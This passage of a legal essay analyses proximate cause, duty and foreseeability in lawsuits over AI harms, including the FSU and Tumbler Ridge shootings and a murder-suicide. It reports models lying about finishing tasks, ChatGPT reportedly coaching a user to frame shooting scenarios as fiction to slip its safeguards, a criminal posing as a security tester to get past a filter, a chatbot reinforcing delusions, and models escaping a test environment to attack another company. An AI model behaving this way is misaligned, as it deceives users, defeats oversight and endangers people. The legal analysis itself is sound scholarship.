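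Each side will therefore describe the harm in whatever way suits it. *Hines v. Morrow* (1921) is a favourite classroom example. A railway had left a mudhole at a road crossing, and a man with a wooden leg tried to help pull out a vehicle stuck there. His wooden leg sank into the mud, and the tow rope caught his other leg and broke it. No railway manager could have foreseen that sequence of events. But his lawyers described him as a traveller hurt while getting out of a hole that the railway should have repaired, and he won.

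In the clinic case, at least three descriptions are available:

| Description of the harm | Who would prefer it | Could the developer have foreseen it? |
|---|---|---|
| A dosing error after another company fine-tuned the model on unrepresentative records | The developer | Probably not in those terms |
| An unsafe dose from a medical product built on the model | The patient, if the broadest description fails | Yes, if it should have known that customers built such products |
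| Harm from wrong medical output | The patient | Almost certainly |

Section 29 supports choosing the middle description. Careful competitors run medical tests because their models might recommend unsafe treatment, such as an excessive dose. The first description includes the fine-tuning and the unrepresentative records, which explain how the error reached the patient but do not change the kind of injury. The last is too broad because it would cover someone who gets an alarming but wrong answer from a chatbot, panics, and crashes on the way to hospital. Most judges would hesitate to treat that crash as the sort of accident medical tests exist to prevent.

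The developer's best reply is that it sold access to a general-purpose model and could not foresee every product. This argument is weaker for medicine than for an obscure use, and weaker still if the integrator's requests were full of prescriptions. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that general-purpose developers are usually not liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses does not settle this point, because a use can be foreseeable even if it was insufficiently tested.

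Courts also have to choose how much risk to count, and Kowert contrasts two approaches. Suppose, as an invented example, that the skipped tests would have cost $2 million and prevented $3 million of expected harm, of which $500,000 came from overdoses in patients with weak kidneys and the rest from misdiagnosis and other medical errors. Skipping the tests was careless because the expected harm exceeded their cost. Under the older "refocused breach" approach, a court considers whether the risk that materialised would have justified the precaution by itself. The $500,000 overdose risk would not have justified $2 million of tests, so a patient who suffered an overdose would lose. Under the "array of risks" approach, which Kowert describes as the modern trend, the overdose only has to be among the risks that together made the conduct careless, so the patient would win.

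The difference is especially large for general-purpose models, whose risks are spread over thousands of uses. A test may be plainly worth running when those uses are considered together, even if no single use would justify it. Under the older approach, a developer that skipped the test might escape liability for every resulting injury.

### Predictable surprises

Many writers argue that AI errors are foreseeable as a class even when no one could have predicted a particular error. The law firm Hogan Lovells advises that plaintiffs can now point to recognised categories of risk, such as bias, hallucination (confident but invented output) and overreliance by users. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues instead that manufacturers have only a tenuous ability to foresee harm because newer systems take unplanned actions. This is largely the same disagreement about description, since particular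 actions are hard to foresee but the injuries they might cause are often ordinary.

In *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) modelled an AI system writing a legal brief. It produced several stretches of sound text before inventing a case at a step they could calculate, and they conclude that fabrication is a foreseeable engineering risk. Their physics may not settle the matter, because the model has a single attention head, one small component of a real system, and uses vectors they chose for illustration. The long list of lawyers whom judges have caught filing invented cases is much better evidence that such errors were foreseeable, and it also shows that the lawyers could have foreseen them.

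Yao (2026) makes a similar objection in *Acting with AI*, arguing that general foreseeability helps to establish that somebody had a duty of care but does not divide the fault among several parties. In the clinic case, the developer, the integrator and the clinic could all have foreseen a wrong dose. Yao is right, but courts can divide fault separately, so the objection is no reason to reject the general approach to proximate cause.

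More seriously, some of the proposed classes describe a cause rather than a kind of harm. "Misalignment", meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer or user intended, could lead to anything from a rude email to a death. In *The Wagon Mound*, people knew that spilled oil does damage, but the wharf's owner still had to show that fire was foreseeable. Similarly, a plaintiff would need to show that the developer could have foreseen misbehaviour leading to this kind of injury, not just that the model would sometimes misbehave.

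Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, is more concerned with who can foresee harm. Ordinary people judge a system by how sensibly it talks, so they expect it to understand the world as a person would. Rane gives the example of an image classifier that seemed to recognise wolves but had learned to recognise snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. Developers could discover such problems by testing, but they have little reason to look for them or tell anyone. The paradox is that only developers could make the harm foreseeable, and they are better off if they don't.

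Rane wants courts to presume that AI systems behave less predictably than people, and that nobody should use them for decisions that could seriously hurt someone. A developer could rebut these presumptions with published behavioural tests, checks by independent experts on a representative range of real uses, and another review before anyone used the model for a new purpose. The last requirement fits the clinic case well, because the integrator turned a general model into a dosing assistant without testing it on enough patients with weak kidneys.

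The proposal is less clear about proximate cause. Rane calls AI behaviour "foreseeably unforeseeable", but expecting surprises does not necessarily mean knowing what they will be. Drug companies know that new medicines often have unknown side effects, but American courts generally require them to warn only about risks they knew of or could have discovered. Rane also suggests that a company that shares bad test results should be less responsible for later accidents. Under ordinary negligence law, those results would make the accidents more foreseeable and could make the company more likely to lose. Courts or legislatures would have to protect companies that disclose, or the presumption might discourage the testing Rane wants.

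### Abungu's proposals

Abungu argues that developers should not benefit from unpredictability they chose, and that courts should therefore relax the foreseeability requirement. Engineers always decide what to specify and what to leave out. Abungu calls these decisions "abstraction choices", a term from earlier work by Andrew Selbst and two co-authors. AI developers specify a goal and let training find the way to reach it, because this produces more capable systems than rules that people can read. The proposals cover physical and mental injuries caused by AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight.

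Abungu would make the main change at the duty stage, where judges can dismiss a claim before a jury hears it. Oregon courts already presume a duty in effect, so they need no change. Iowa and Nebraska courts presume one unless there is a strong policy reason against it, and Abungu would accept only extraordinary reasons, such as national security. In New York and other states where judges look closely at the facts, Abungu would have judges recognise a duty whenever an AI agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction injures someone. Abungu would leave breach and proximate cause unchanged.

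In one of Abungu's examples, which resembles the clinic case, a hospital's AI agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. Under the fact-specific approach, the developer could argue that nobody would have predicted this particular scheduling error, and might win without a trial. Under Abungu's rule, the family would only have to show that a malfunctioning agent had caused a personal injury. The jury would then decide whether the developer had been careless and whether the death was a foreseeable result.

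This would be a modest change in states such as Arizona and Wisconsin, which have already removed foreseeability from the duty analysis, as the third Restatement recommends. It would be a large change in New York, whose highest court refused to recognise a duty in the handgun case partly because the duty might extend to every gunshot victim. A category that includes all misuse of an agent is at least as wide.

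The argument from choice shows carelessness better than it shows foreseeability. A developer can deliberately choose an opaque design without being able to know that it will cause a certain kind of injury. But the choice may be careless if a simpler method would work. Doctors already have formulas for adjusting doses to kidney function, so a jury might well ask why anyone used a language model for that. This criticism applies mainly to the integrator, which chose the model for the job. Abungu's rule would also not cover the clinic patient, because a doctor had to approve each dose.

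Abungu may be too confident that claims which survive the duty stage will reach a jury, since judges can decide proximate cause themselves if they think no reasonable juror could disagree. Abungu also writes that an unexpected chain of events can defeat a plaintiff, but mistakenly cites *Bunting v. Hogsett* for this. In that case, a collision sent a railway engine around a circular track until it hit the same passenger train again, and the court held the passenger's injury foreseeable. If anything, the case supports Abungu's broader view that this part of the law is already fairly favorable to plaintiffs.

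### What a published risk report proves

AI developers have written about what might go wrong with their systems, which makes it harder for them to argue that they could not have foreseen a harm. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), courts have long admitted a company's safety reports and risk analyses as evidence of what it knew or could have foreseen. Ramakrishnan cites a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026, and a report by the evaluation group METR in which companies describe models lying to users about whether they had finished a task. Rane is therefore wrong to state that the main developers of closed models publish no such testing.

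The content of a report matters more than its existence. If the developer in the clinic case had published a warning about unsafe doses, it could hardly deny that an overdose was foreseeable, and the parties would argue instead about whether it had taken adequate precautions. A general warning proves much less. Several AI chief executives have warned that AI might end the world, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that it would be odd for developers then to say they cannot predict harm. This is a fair debating point, but a warning about human extinction doesn't make a kidney patient's overdose any more foreseeable.

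A developer that has nothing to publish because it skipped the tests can still be liable, since courts consider what it should have known as well as what it knew. The patient could use competitors' reports to show that dosing errors were a familiar problem. Jurors have to judge foreseeability without hindsight, but a developer that hosts its model decides every day to keep it available. If another clinic complained about doses in the third month, the overdose in the fourteenth was foreseeable even if nobody could have predicted it at release.

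Perhaps for these reasons, developers seem not to argue that their models' behaviour was unforeseeable. Ramakrishnan found no lawsuit over a model's dangerously misaligned behaviour in which the developer claimed that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers said instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. Ramakrishnan adds that pleading helplessness would invite punitive damages, because it amounts to admitting that the company released a dangerous product it could not control.

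The same evidence gives companies a reason not to look for risks, because a thorough report can show that a developer was careful but also that it knew of the danger. Ramakrishnan regards this disincentive as one of the worst side effects of liability, since the public depends on developers to discover the risks of their own models. Existing evidence rules offer limited help. In federal courts, Rule 407 prevents a plaintiff from using a repair made after an injury to prove negligence, so the developer can fix the dosing fault without helping the patient prove her case. The rule does not protect a risk report written before the injury.

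### Losses that pass through someone else

Foreseeability is sometimes not enough for liability. When one person's loss results from an injury to someone else, American courts often require a more direct connection, and in these cases they come closest to counting the steps between the act and the harm. In an early example, *Ryan v. New York Central Railroad* (1866), a railway carelessly set fire to its own woodshed, and the fire spread to a house 130 feet away. The court would have made the railway pay for the first building to catch fire, but not for others beyond it.

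The leading modern case is *Holmes v. Securities Investor Protection Corporation* (1992). The corporation, which reimburses customers when a stockbroking firm fails, sued Robert Holmes under a federal racketeering statute, alleging that he had taken part in a scheme to manipulate share prices. Two firms had failed when the scheme collapsed, and the corporation had paid their customers nearly $13 million. The US Supreme Court required "some direct relation between the injury asserted and the injurious conduct alleged". It found none, since the customers had lost money only because the firms had.

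The court gave three practical reasons. It is difficult to tell how much of an indirect loss the wrong caused. Courts would need complicated rules to stop people at different distances from the wrong from recovering for the same loss. And the direct victims can usually be trusted to sue.

In *Bank of America v. Miami* (2017), the city alleged that banks had breached the Fair Housing Act by making unfair loans to Black and Latino residents. Borrowers defaulted, the banks foreclosed, houses stood empty, nearby property lost value, and the city collected less tax and spent more on services. A lower court had thought it enough that the city's losses were foreseeable. The Supreme Court disagreed, because a housing violation can cause "ripples of harm" far beyond the defendant's misconduct. It quoted a general tendency in the law of damages "not to go beyond the first step", but did not say exactly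 where the limit was. One lower court then accepted Miami's claim for lost taxes, but the Supreme Court vacated that ruling after the city dropped its case. Another lower court rejected similar claims by Oakland in 2021.

*Holmes* and *Miami* interpret federal statutes, but judges have applied the same ideas to ordinary tort claims. In 1999 a federal appeals court refused to let union health funds recover the cost of treating smokers from tobacco companies, since the funds had lost money only because the smokers were ill. An AI developer could make the same argument if the clinic patient's health insurer sued for its own losses, or if a city sued over tax revenue it lost when a faulty model disrupted local businesses. Insurers, however, can often recover what they have paid by taking over the patient's claim.

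The rule should not bar the family's claim in the ransomware case, even though the attack harmed the patient through its effect on the hospital. The hospital's losses are its repair bills and lost income. The patient's death is a separate injury for which the hospital cannot sue, so the defendant would not pay twice for the same loss, and no other victim is better placed to bring the claim.

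## Users who harm themselves or others

In the ransomware case, a criminal chose to attack the hospital, and any developer the family sues will argue that this choice was a superseding cause, which would relieve the developer of liability. Developers can raise the same defence when a user dies by suicide or kills someone after long conversations with a chatbot.

### Free, deliberate and informed acts

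*Causation in the Law* (1959), by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, is the classic account of this defence. They argued that people trace a harm back to a free, deliberate and informed human act and usually stop there. If someone drops a lit cigarette in dry bracken and a breeze spreads the flames, we say he burned down the forest. If a stranger then deliberately pours petrol on the flames, we say the stranger burned it down, although the cigarette was just as necessary to the fire. An act under threat is not free, and a nurse who injects poison from a mislabelled bottle is not informed, so neither act breaks the causal chain.

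Older American cases often followed this pattern. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (1910), a derailed tank car spilled gasoline into a street, and a man struck a match. Kentucky's highest court held that the railway could be liable if he had carelessly lit a cigar, but not if he had meant to start a fire.

The modern rule depends less on the later person's state of mind. Under section 449 of the second Restatement, another person's act, even a crime, does not relieve the defendant of liability if the likelihood of that act is one of the hazards that made the defendant careless. In the third Restatement, section 19 recognises that conduct can be careless because it foreseeably permits someone else's misconduct, and section 34 applies the familiar risk standard to harm that an independent act helped to cause. *Hines v. Garrett* (1921) is an example. A railway carried a young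 woman almost a mile past her station and left her to walk back through a place called Hoboes' Hollow, where two men raped her. Virginia's highest court held that the crimes did not excuse the railway, because the danger of an attack made it careless to leave her there.

Liability therefore depends heavily on what the missing precaution was meant to prevent. Suppose a doctor in the clinic case noticed the dosing fault and used it to murder a patient. The murder would probably be a superseding cause, because medical tests are meant to prevent accidental overdoses. Misuse tests, however, are meant to keep criminals from getting help, so a developer that was careless to skip them can hardly argue that a criminal's use of the model relieves it of liability.

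Under the modern rule, the superseding-cause defence adds little to a company's argument that it was not careless, so companies have a strong reason to argue instead that they owed the victim no duty.

### The anthrax letters

The best precedent for plaintiffs on that point comes from Florida. In the autumn of 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax, and Robert Stevens, who worked for a media company in Boca Raton, inhaled it and died. His widow sued the federal government and Battelle, a private research institute. She alleged that poor security had let someone take the anthrax from a laboratory, and that samples had been going missing from the army's laboratory since 1992. The government replied that it had no duty to protect a stranger from an unidentified criminal it could not control.

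In *United States of America v. Maureen Stevens*, Justice Anstead (2008), writing for four of the five judges who took part, held that a laboratory handling materials such as anthrax owes the public a duty of reasonable care. Florida recognises a duty whenever someone's conduct creates a "foreseeable zone of risk", and the duty grows with the risk. A person who merely fails to act usually has no duty to stop a criminal without a special relationship to the criminal or the victim. But the laboratories had chosen to work with anthrax, so Anstead treated weak security as a careless way of doing that work, much as failing to blow a train's whistle is a careless way of driving the train.

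Few cases favour a distant victim as strongly as this one. The killer acted deliberately, nobody had identified him, and Stevens was one of millions of people the letters might have reached. The reasoning would apply almost unchanged if a thief stole the weights of a model that its developer considered too dangerous to release.

However, the decision only let the widow's case continue, and Anstead noted that she might still fail to prove proximate cause. In 2009 the case returned to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that had asked Florida's judges about the duty. The government settled for $2.5 million in 2011, so no court decided whether the theft and the mailing broke the chain of causation. Justice Wells, dissenting, thought the law of strict liability should govern, and that any duty should cover only people whom the laboratory should recognise as likely to be injured.

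It is also unclear how dangerous something has to be. A later Florida court relied on *Stevens* in *Herndon v. Shands Teaching Hospital and Clinics, Inc.*, where a killer had used drugs from the hospital where he worked. The dissenting judge objected that anthrax kills on contact, whereas the drugs were harmful only if someone injected them. Another Florida court found that a gun distributor owed no duty to a teacher whom a student had shot, even if the shooting was foreseeable. A general-purpose chatbot is more like the hospital drugs or the gun than like anthrax, because it has many lawful uses and harms nobody until someone acts on its answers. A model that could guide a beginner through making a pathogen would be much closer to anthrax.

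### Suicide as a superseding cause

Courts long treated suicide as a free act that relieved everyone else of liability. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1882), a passenger injured in a train collision lost his sanity and killed himself eight months later. The US Supreme Court held that his own act, not the railway's carelessness, was the proximate cause of his death.

Later judges made two main exceptions. One applies when the defendant caused the mental illness that led to the suicide. Some American courts require that the person acted on an uncontrollable impulse or could not understand the act, while others accept less. English law is more generous to claimants. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), a machine at a car factory severely injured a worker, who became depressed and killed himself nearly six years later. The House of Lords held his employer liable for the death because the depression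 had impaired his judgment, so his choice was not fully free.

The other exception covers people with a duty to prevent suicide, such as jailers and psychiatric hospitals. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police* (1999), a man died by suicide in a London police cell even though the officers knew he was at risk. He was of sound mind, so Hart and Honoré's test would have treated his act as the cause. The House of Lords held the police liable because their duty would be meaningless if the act it was meant to prevent excused them. It halved the damages because he shared responsibility.

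Suits against chatbot developers draw on both exceptions. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) describes a typical suit, in which the family of a user named Shamblin alleges that OpenAI released GPT-4o without warning of psychological dependency, kept extensive data about his suicidal thoughts, and could have designed the chatbot to end such conversations or escalate a crisis. Dependency fits the exception for illness that the defendant caused. The stored data are evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger, but knowledge alone does not put a software company in a jailer's position, because a user, unlike a prisoner, can usually leave or call a friend.

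A "no duty" ruling can end such a claim before anyone examines what the chatbot did. Judges decide duty as a matter of law, often while assuming that every allegation in the complaint is true, so the plaintiff may never obtain the company's records. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), parents sued over the suicide of their son, whom several pastors had counselled. California's Supreme Court held that counsellors who were not therapists had no duty to refer him to one, partly because such a duty might discourage people from offering help. OpenAI could make a similar argument about a general-purpose chatbot. But the pastors offered personal counselling for free, while a company sells a product to the public and can change how that product responds to every user.

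The argument does not always succeed. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother's claim over her son's suicide go ahead. The Superior Court of California may rule on the argument in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which groups several suits against OpenAI, including Shamblin's. One judge's view of duty could therefore affect all of those suits.

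### Enabling, failing to warn, and aiding

When a user attacks someone else, plaintiffs have three separate theories, though lawsuits and news reports often run them together:

| Theory | What the developer allegedly did wrong | What it had to know | Main precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless enabling | Gave help that a careful developer would have withheld | It should have foreseen this kind of misuse | *Stevens* |
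| Failure to warn of a dangerous user | Did not alert the police or the victim | It knew, or should have known, that this user was dangerous | *Tarasoff* |
| Aiding and abetting | Consciously took part in the wrong | It knew about the wrong and chose to help | *Taamneh* |

In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a student told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a woman whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police briefly detained him and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who recognises, or should recognise, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The duty rests on the special relationship between therapist and patient, so a plaintiff suing a chatbot company would have to persuade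 a court that the company has a comparable relationship with its users.

The *Tarasoff* duty is also limited to identifiable victims, and not all courts accept it. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the county had released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood if freed, and he did so within a day. The California Supreme Court, which had also decided *Tarasoff*, found no duty to warn because he had not threatened an identifiable child. A Florida appeals court declined to adopt *Tarasoff* in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991). A school shooter who never names a victim is therefore a difficult case even in California.

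There are also practical reasons to be cautious about a duty to report users. Suppose one in ten million of a chatbot's 800 million users is planning an attack, and a detection system flags 90 percent of them along with one in every 10,000 harmless users. The system would flag 72 attackers and about 80,000 other people. Reporting everyone it flagged would send the police more than a thousand false alarms for each real plot and expose many private conversations. This objection is much weaker when trained staff have read a user's messages and concluded that the user is dangerous.

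Aiding and abetting requires much more than carelessness. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in Islamic State's 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal anti-terrorism statute because the group had used their platforms to recruit and raise money. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Justice Thomas wrote that aiding means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation", and that the companies had provided the group with the same services they provided to everyone else.

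The court applied that reasoning to guns in *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico alleged that American gun makers kept selling to dealers they knew supplied traffickers. A federal statute protects gun makers from most suits over crimes committed with their products, but has an exception for makers that knowingly break the law. Justice Kagan, writing for a unanimous court, found that Mexico had not plausibly alleged aiding and abetting, since it had not tied the makers to particular illegal sales. The court did not rule on proximate cause.

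Neither decision prevents an ordinary negligence claim against AI developers, though developers will cite both. The plaintiffs in *Taamneh* had to prove conscious participation because they sued for aiding under a statute. Mexico had to prove a knowing violation to overcome gun makers' immunity, which AI developers do not share. A plaintiff who claims that a developer carelessly enabled harm needs to prove only that the developer should have foreseen the misuse.

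*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) shows what a successful aiding claim might look like. A murderer had followed a manual for contract killers, and the victims' families sued its publisher. The publisher conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it had intended criminals to use the book. A federal appeals court let the suit proceed. Few mainstream AI developers would intend criminals to use their products, although the seller of a chatbot advertised to fraudsters might.

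### The Florida State University shooting

A gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University on 17 April 2025. Prosecutors accuse Phoenix Ikner, a student there, of the shooting. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports that he has pleaded not guilty. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one victim, filed *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) in federal court in Florida in May 2026 and also sued Ikner.

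Joshi alleges that Ikner discussed his plans with ChatGPT for months. According to her complaint, ChatGPT identified his guns from photographs and explained how to use them, and he consulted it again in his car shortly before he opened fire. Prosecutors also say ChatGPT advised him on where and when he would find the most people; OpenAI denied wrongdoing (Fortune, 2026).

Her claims include gross negligence, defective design and failure to warn. She describes ChatGPT as "a substantial factor" and argues that OpenAI should have built it to recognise the pattern across conversations and refer it to a human. Using the language of *Stevens*, she alleges that the product created a "substantial zone of danger". This is sensible, because a federal court must follow Florida's Supreme Court on questions of Florida law. She also argues that OpenAI Foundation voluntarily took on a duty to humanity through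 its stated safety mission. This is less convincing, because companies often announce broad aims that nobody relies on for protection.

Factual cause requires looking at each piece of advice separately. On Joshi's own account, the shotgun failed to fire and Ikner switched to a handgun, so advice about the shotgun probably made no difference to her husband's death unless it encouraged Ikner to begin the attack. Advice about when the student union was busiest could matter more, because her husband was visiting the campus for work and might not have been there at another hour. OpenAI could reply that any student knows when the union is busy.

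OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what Ikner planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. These arguments work better against the claim that OpenAI should have alerted someone than against the claim that ChatGPT should have refused to help. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that Joshi has also opposed a free-speech defence under the First Amendment.

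Joshi has some support from *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to find a disc jockey driving around the city, and two teenagers racing after him forced a motorist off the road, killing the motorist. California's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station and rejected its free-speech defence because the broadcast had created the danger. The decision does not bind a Florida court, and Joshi has to prove that ChatGPT did something comparable to the station's urging its listeners to hurry.

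Other survivors have sued, including Madison Askins and Reese Gourley. Askins's complaint, *Askins v. OpenAI Foundation*, also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reports Gourley's suit. The Florida Attorney General's Office has filed a civil consumer protection suit against OpenAI and opened a criminal investigation.

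### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. Two of the victims were relatives, and the other six were at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police, and she had opened another. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" for not alerting the police, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

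Victims of the Tumbler Ridge school shooting and their families sued OpenAI for negligence in California. Witnesses filed another 30 suits around the start of September, and British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for leaving mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province filed its own suit on 21 September (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). It alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

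If that allegation is true, the case for a duty to warn is stronger than in Florida, because OpenAI's staff had already identified this user as dangerous. The plaintiffs would still have to establish a special relationship or some other source of duty, and prove that a report in June would have prevented an attack the following February. As in the clinic case, prevention would have depended on a series of steps, any of which could have failed. The police would have had to take the report seriously, find legal grounds to act, and do something whose effect lasted eight months.

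ChatGPT's reported replies to her support a separate claim of careless enabling. The Canadian Press cites reports in *Mother Jones* that the chatbot praised an ammunition device she had made, suggested improvements, and advised her to present shooting scenarios as fiction to get around its safeguards. A plaintiff who relied on those conversations would have to show that the replies contributed to the attack, but would not have to guess what the police would have done.

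OpenAI has so far focused on which courts should hear the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that the company filed dozens of motions in September. It argued that the cases belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, schools, mental-health care and gun laws. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered most of the chat logs to be released on 8 December, but kept conversations about weapons and explosives sealed for now. Her ruling decided only what the public could read, though in it she called ChatGPT's responses to a self-described minor with mental health problems a "central issue".

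### The deaths of Suzanne Adams and Stein-Erik Soelberg

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Connecticut and then killed himself. Both estates sued OpenAI that December, his in federal court and hers in a California state court. His estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his delusions over hundreds of hours, including his beliefs that people had implanted computer chips in his brain and that his mother was trying to kill him. It also alleges that the deaths would not have happened "but for" his relationship with the chatbot, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

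These allegations fit even Hart and Honoré's stricter test. A man who attacks his mother because he falsely believes she is about to murder him is not acting on accurate information, and severe psychosis may leave him little freedom to choose. The more of the delusion the estates can attribute to ChatGPT, the weaker OpenAI's argument that his acts broke the chain of causation. But his estate also describes a delusional world that he was "more than ready to believe", which OpenAI can use to argue that he would have become violent without the chatbot.

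OpenAI asked the federal court to pause or dismiss his estate's case because the state case was so similar. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, a date recorded in Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused the killing was "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it did so in a way that caused the suicide. OpenAI might also have known of one risk and not the other. The distinction is useful because a developer that had tested only for self-harm might have good evidence of care on the suicide claim and none on the killing. Seeborg did not find that OpenAI caused either death.

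No judge appears to have ruled on duty or causation in any of the three sets of cases by 6 December 2026.

### How people assign causality

If these cases reach juries, jurors' ordinary ideas about causes will matter. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with people in Britain and the United States. Participants read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts, then rated on a scale from 0 to 100 each party's causal role, blame and ability to foresee the loss. They also judged how likely the loss would have been without each party.

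One experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself. The average causality ratings were:

| Story | User | AI |
|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62 |
| User asks for money, and the AI chooses to hack the bank | 51 | 80 |
| AI sets its own goal and hacks the bank | 48 | 78 |

When the user ordered the crime, participants considered the user the greater cause, although the AI carried it out. They thought the loss would have been about equally unlikely without the user as without the AI, so their causality ratings did not simply follow the but-for test. Hart and Honoré would have predicted the higher score for the deliberate wrongdoer.

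Yet participants still saw the developer as important when the user was malicious. In another experiment, the developer had learned from its tests that the AI could attack banks, and released it anyway to beat its competitors. Participants blamed the malicious user more, but rated the developer's causal role about as highly and thought the developer was better able to foresee the harm. In a second version, where the user only asked for money and the developer had skipped the tests, the developer's causality rating did not differ significantly. Mentioning the developer lowered participants' ratings of the user, but less when the user was malicious.

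Another experiment swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the order and a person did the hacking. Participants rated the person as the greater cause. A further experiment described the AI as a language model directing a separate software tool. In the story where the user only asked for money, participants gave the tool a higher causality rating (78) than the model (69). The user's rating fell to 25, compared with 51 when the AI was a single system. A lawyer might therefore influence a jury by choosing how many parts of the AI to describe.

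These results suggest that developers have good reason to seek a judge's ruling before trial. But participants read a short story about stolen money that presented the developer's failings as facts. They heard no defence lawyer, received no legal instructions and did not deliberate. They could also give every party a high score, which is easier than ordering one of them to pay.

### Getting past the safeguards

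The criminal in the ransomware case acted freely, deliberately and with full knowledge, so a court that follows Hart and Honoré would probably rule for the developer. A court that applies section 449 would not treat the crime as a superseding cause if the developer was careless in ignoring the risk of such attacks. The hospital's late security update does not break the chain of causation either, since ordinary carelessness rarely does and criminals look for systems that have not been updated.

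The main dispute would then be over duty. A judge who follows New York's handgun decision might refuse to recognise a duty to every patient in every hospital, but one who follows *Stevens* might recognise it if the model gave criminals unusually powerful help. *Tarasoff* would be of little help to the family unless a developer's staff had flagged the criminal's account. An aiding claim would be of no help, because nothing suggests that any developer meant to assist the criminal.

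Now suppose that the model at first refused, and the criminal got past its safeguards by claiming to be testing the hospital's security. Developers build safeguards because they expect people to try to defeat them, so the trick alone should not be a superseding cause. How hard the safeguards were to defeat is more relevant to whether the developer breached its duty of care. A developer may have been careless if its filter fails to block a simple and well-known trick, but may have taken every reasonable precaution if the filter fails only after weeks of expert work.

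Persistence also affects factual cause. Suppose that each attempt beats the developer's weak filter 20 percent of the time and would beat a reasonable one 5 percent of the time, that attempts are independent, and that anyone who beats the better filter would also have beaten the weaker one. A criminal prepared to try five times has a 67 percent chance of success against the weak filter and a 23 percent chance against the better one. If the attack happens, the probability that the better filter would have stopped it is

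(67 − 23) ÷ 67 = 0.66,

or about 66 percent. For a criminal prepared to try twenty times, the chances are 99 and 64 percent, and the probability falls to about 35 percent. The family could thus win against a developer whose filter stopped too few casual criminals and lose if the criminal was determined. Closing the account after repeated attempts might have been the more useful precaution, and only a developer that hosts its model can take it.

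A product liability claim may be harder to win if someone removes the safeguards. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker's hand went through it. New York's highest court ruled for the manufacturer because the machine had been safe when sold, even though the manufacturer knew the employer altered its machines this way. Six years later, in *Lopez v. Precision Papers*, the same court let a jury consider a claim over a forklift whose overhead guard was easy to remove, because the manufacturer might have designed it for use without the guard. A developer of downloadable weights would want to rely on *Robinson*, but if anyone with modest skill can remove the safeguards, as Ramakrishnan describes, a plaintiff could argue that the model is more like the forklift.

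## When the AI system itself takes the harmful step

In the ransomware case, a person chose to attack and the model only helped. Newer AI systems called agents plan and carry out whole tasks, so the last act before an injury may be the agent's own. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, though nobody had told them to. A developer might argue that such an act relieves it of liability, as a stranger's crime sometimes does.

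### Can an agent's act be a superseding cause?

The developer can argue that the agent chose its own means and that nobody could have predicted the step it took. *Operational Agency* gives an example in which this reasoning would leave nobody liable. A user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches further agents that copy protected material on a huge scale. The user gave a general, lawful instruction, the developer supplied a general-purpose tool, and nobody can sue the agents because they are not legal persons.

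A developer might argue that the AI system's own choice was a superseding cause of the harm. A good reply is that a superseding cause has to come from outside, either from another person or from an extraordinary event such as a freak storm. An agent's behaviour comes from the training and testing that the developer was supposed to do carefully. If a dog bites someone, the owner likewise can't answer that the dog decided to bite. A court can accept this reply without finding that software is incapable of choice, which matters because Ramakrishnan thinks that an agent capable of pursuing goals can have intentions in the sense that tort law requires, whether or not it is conscious.

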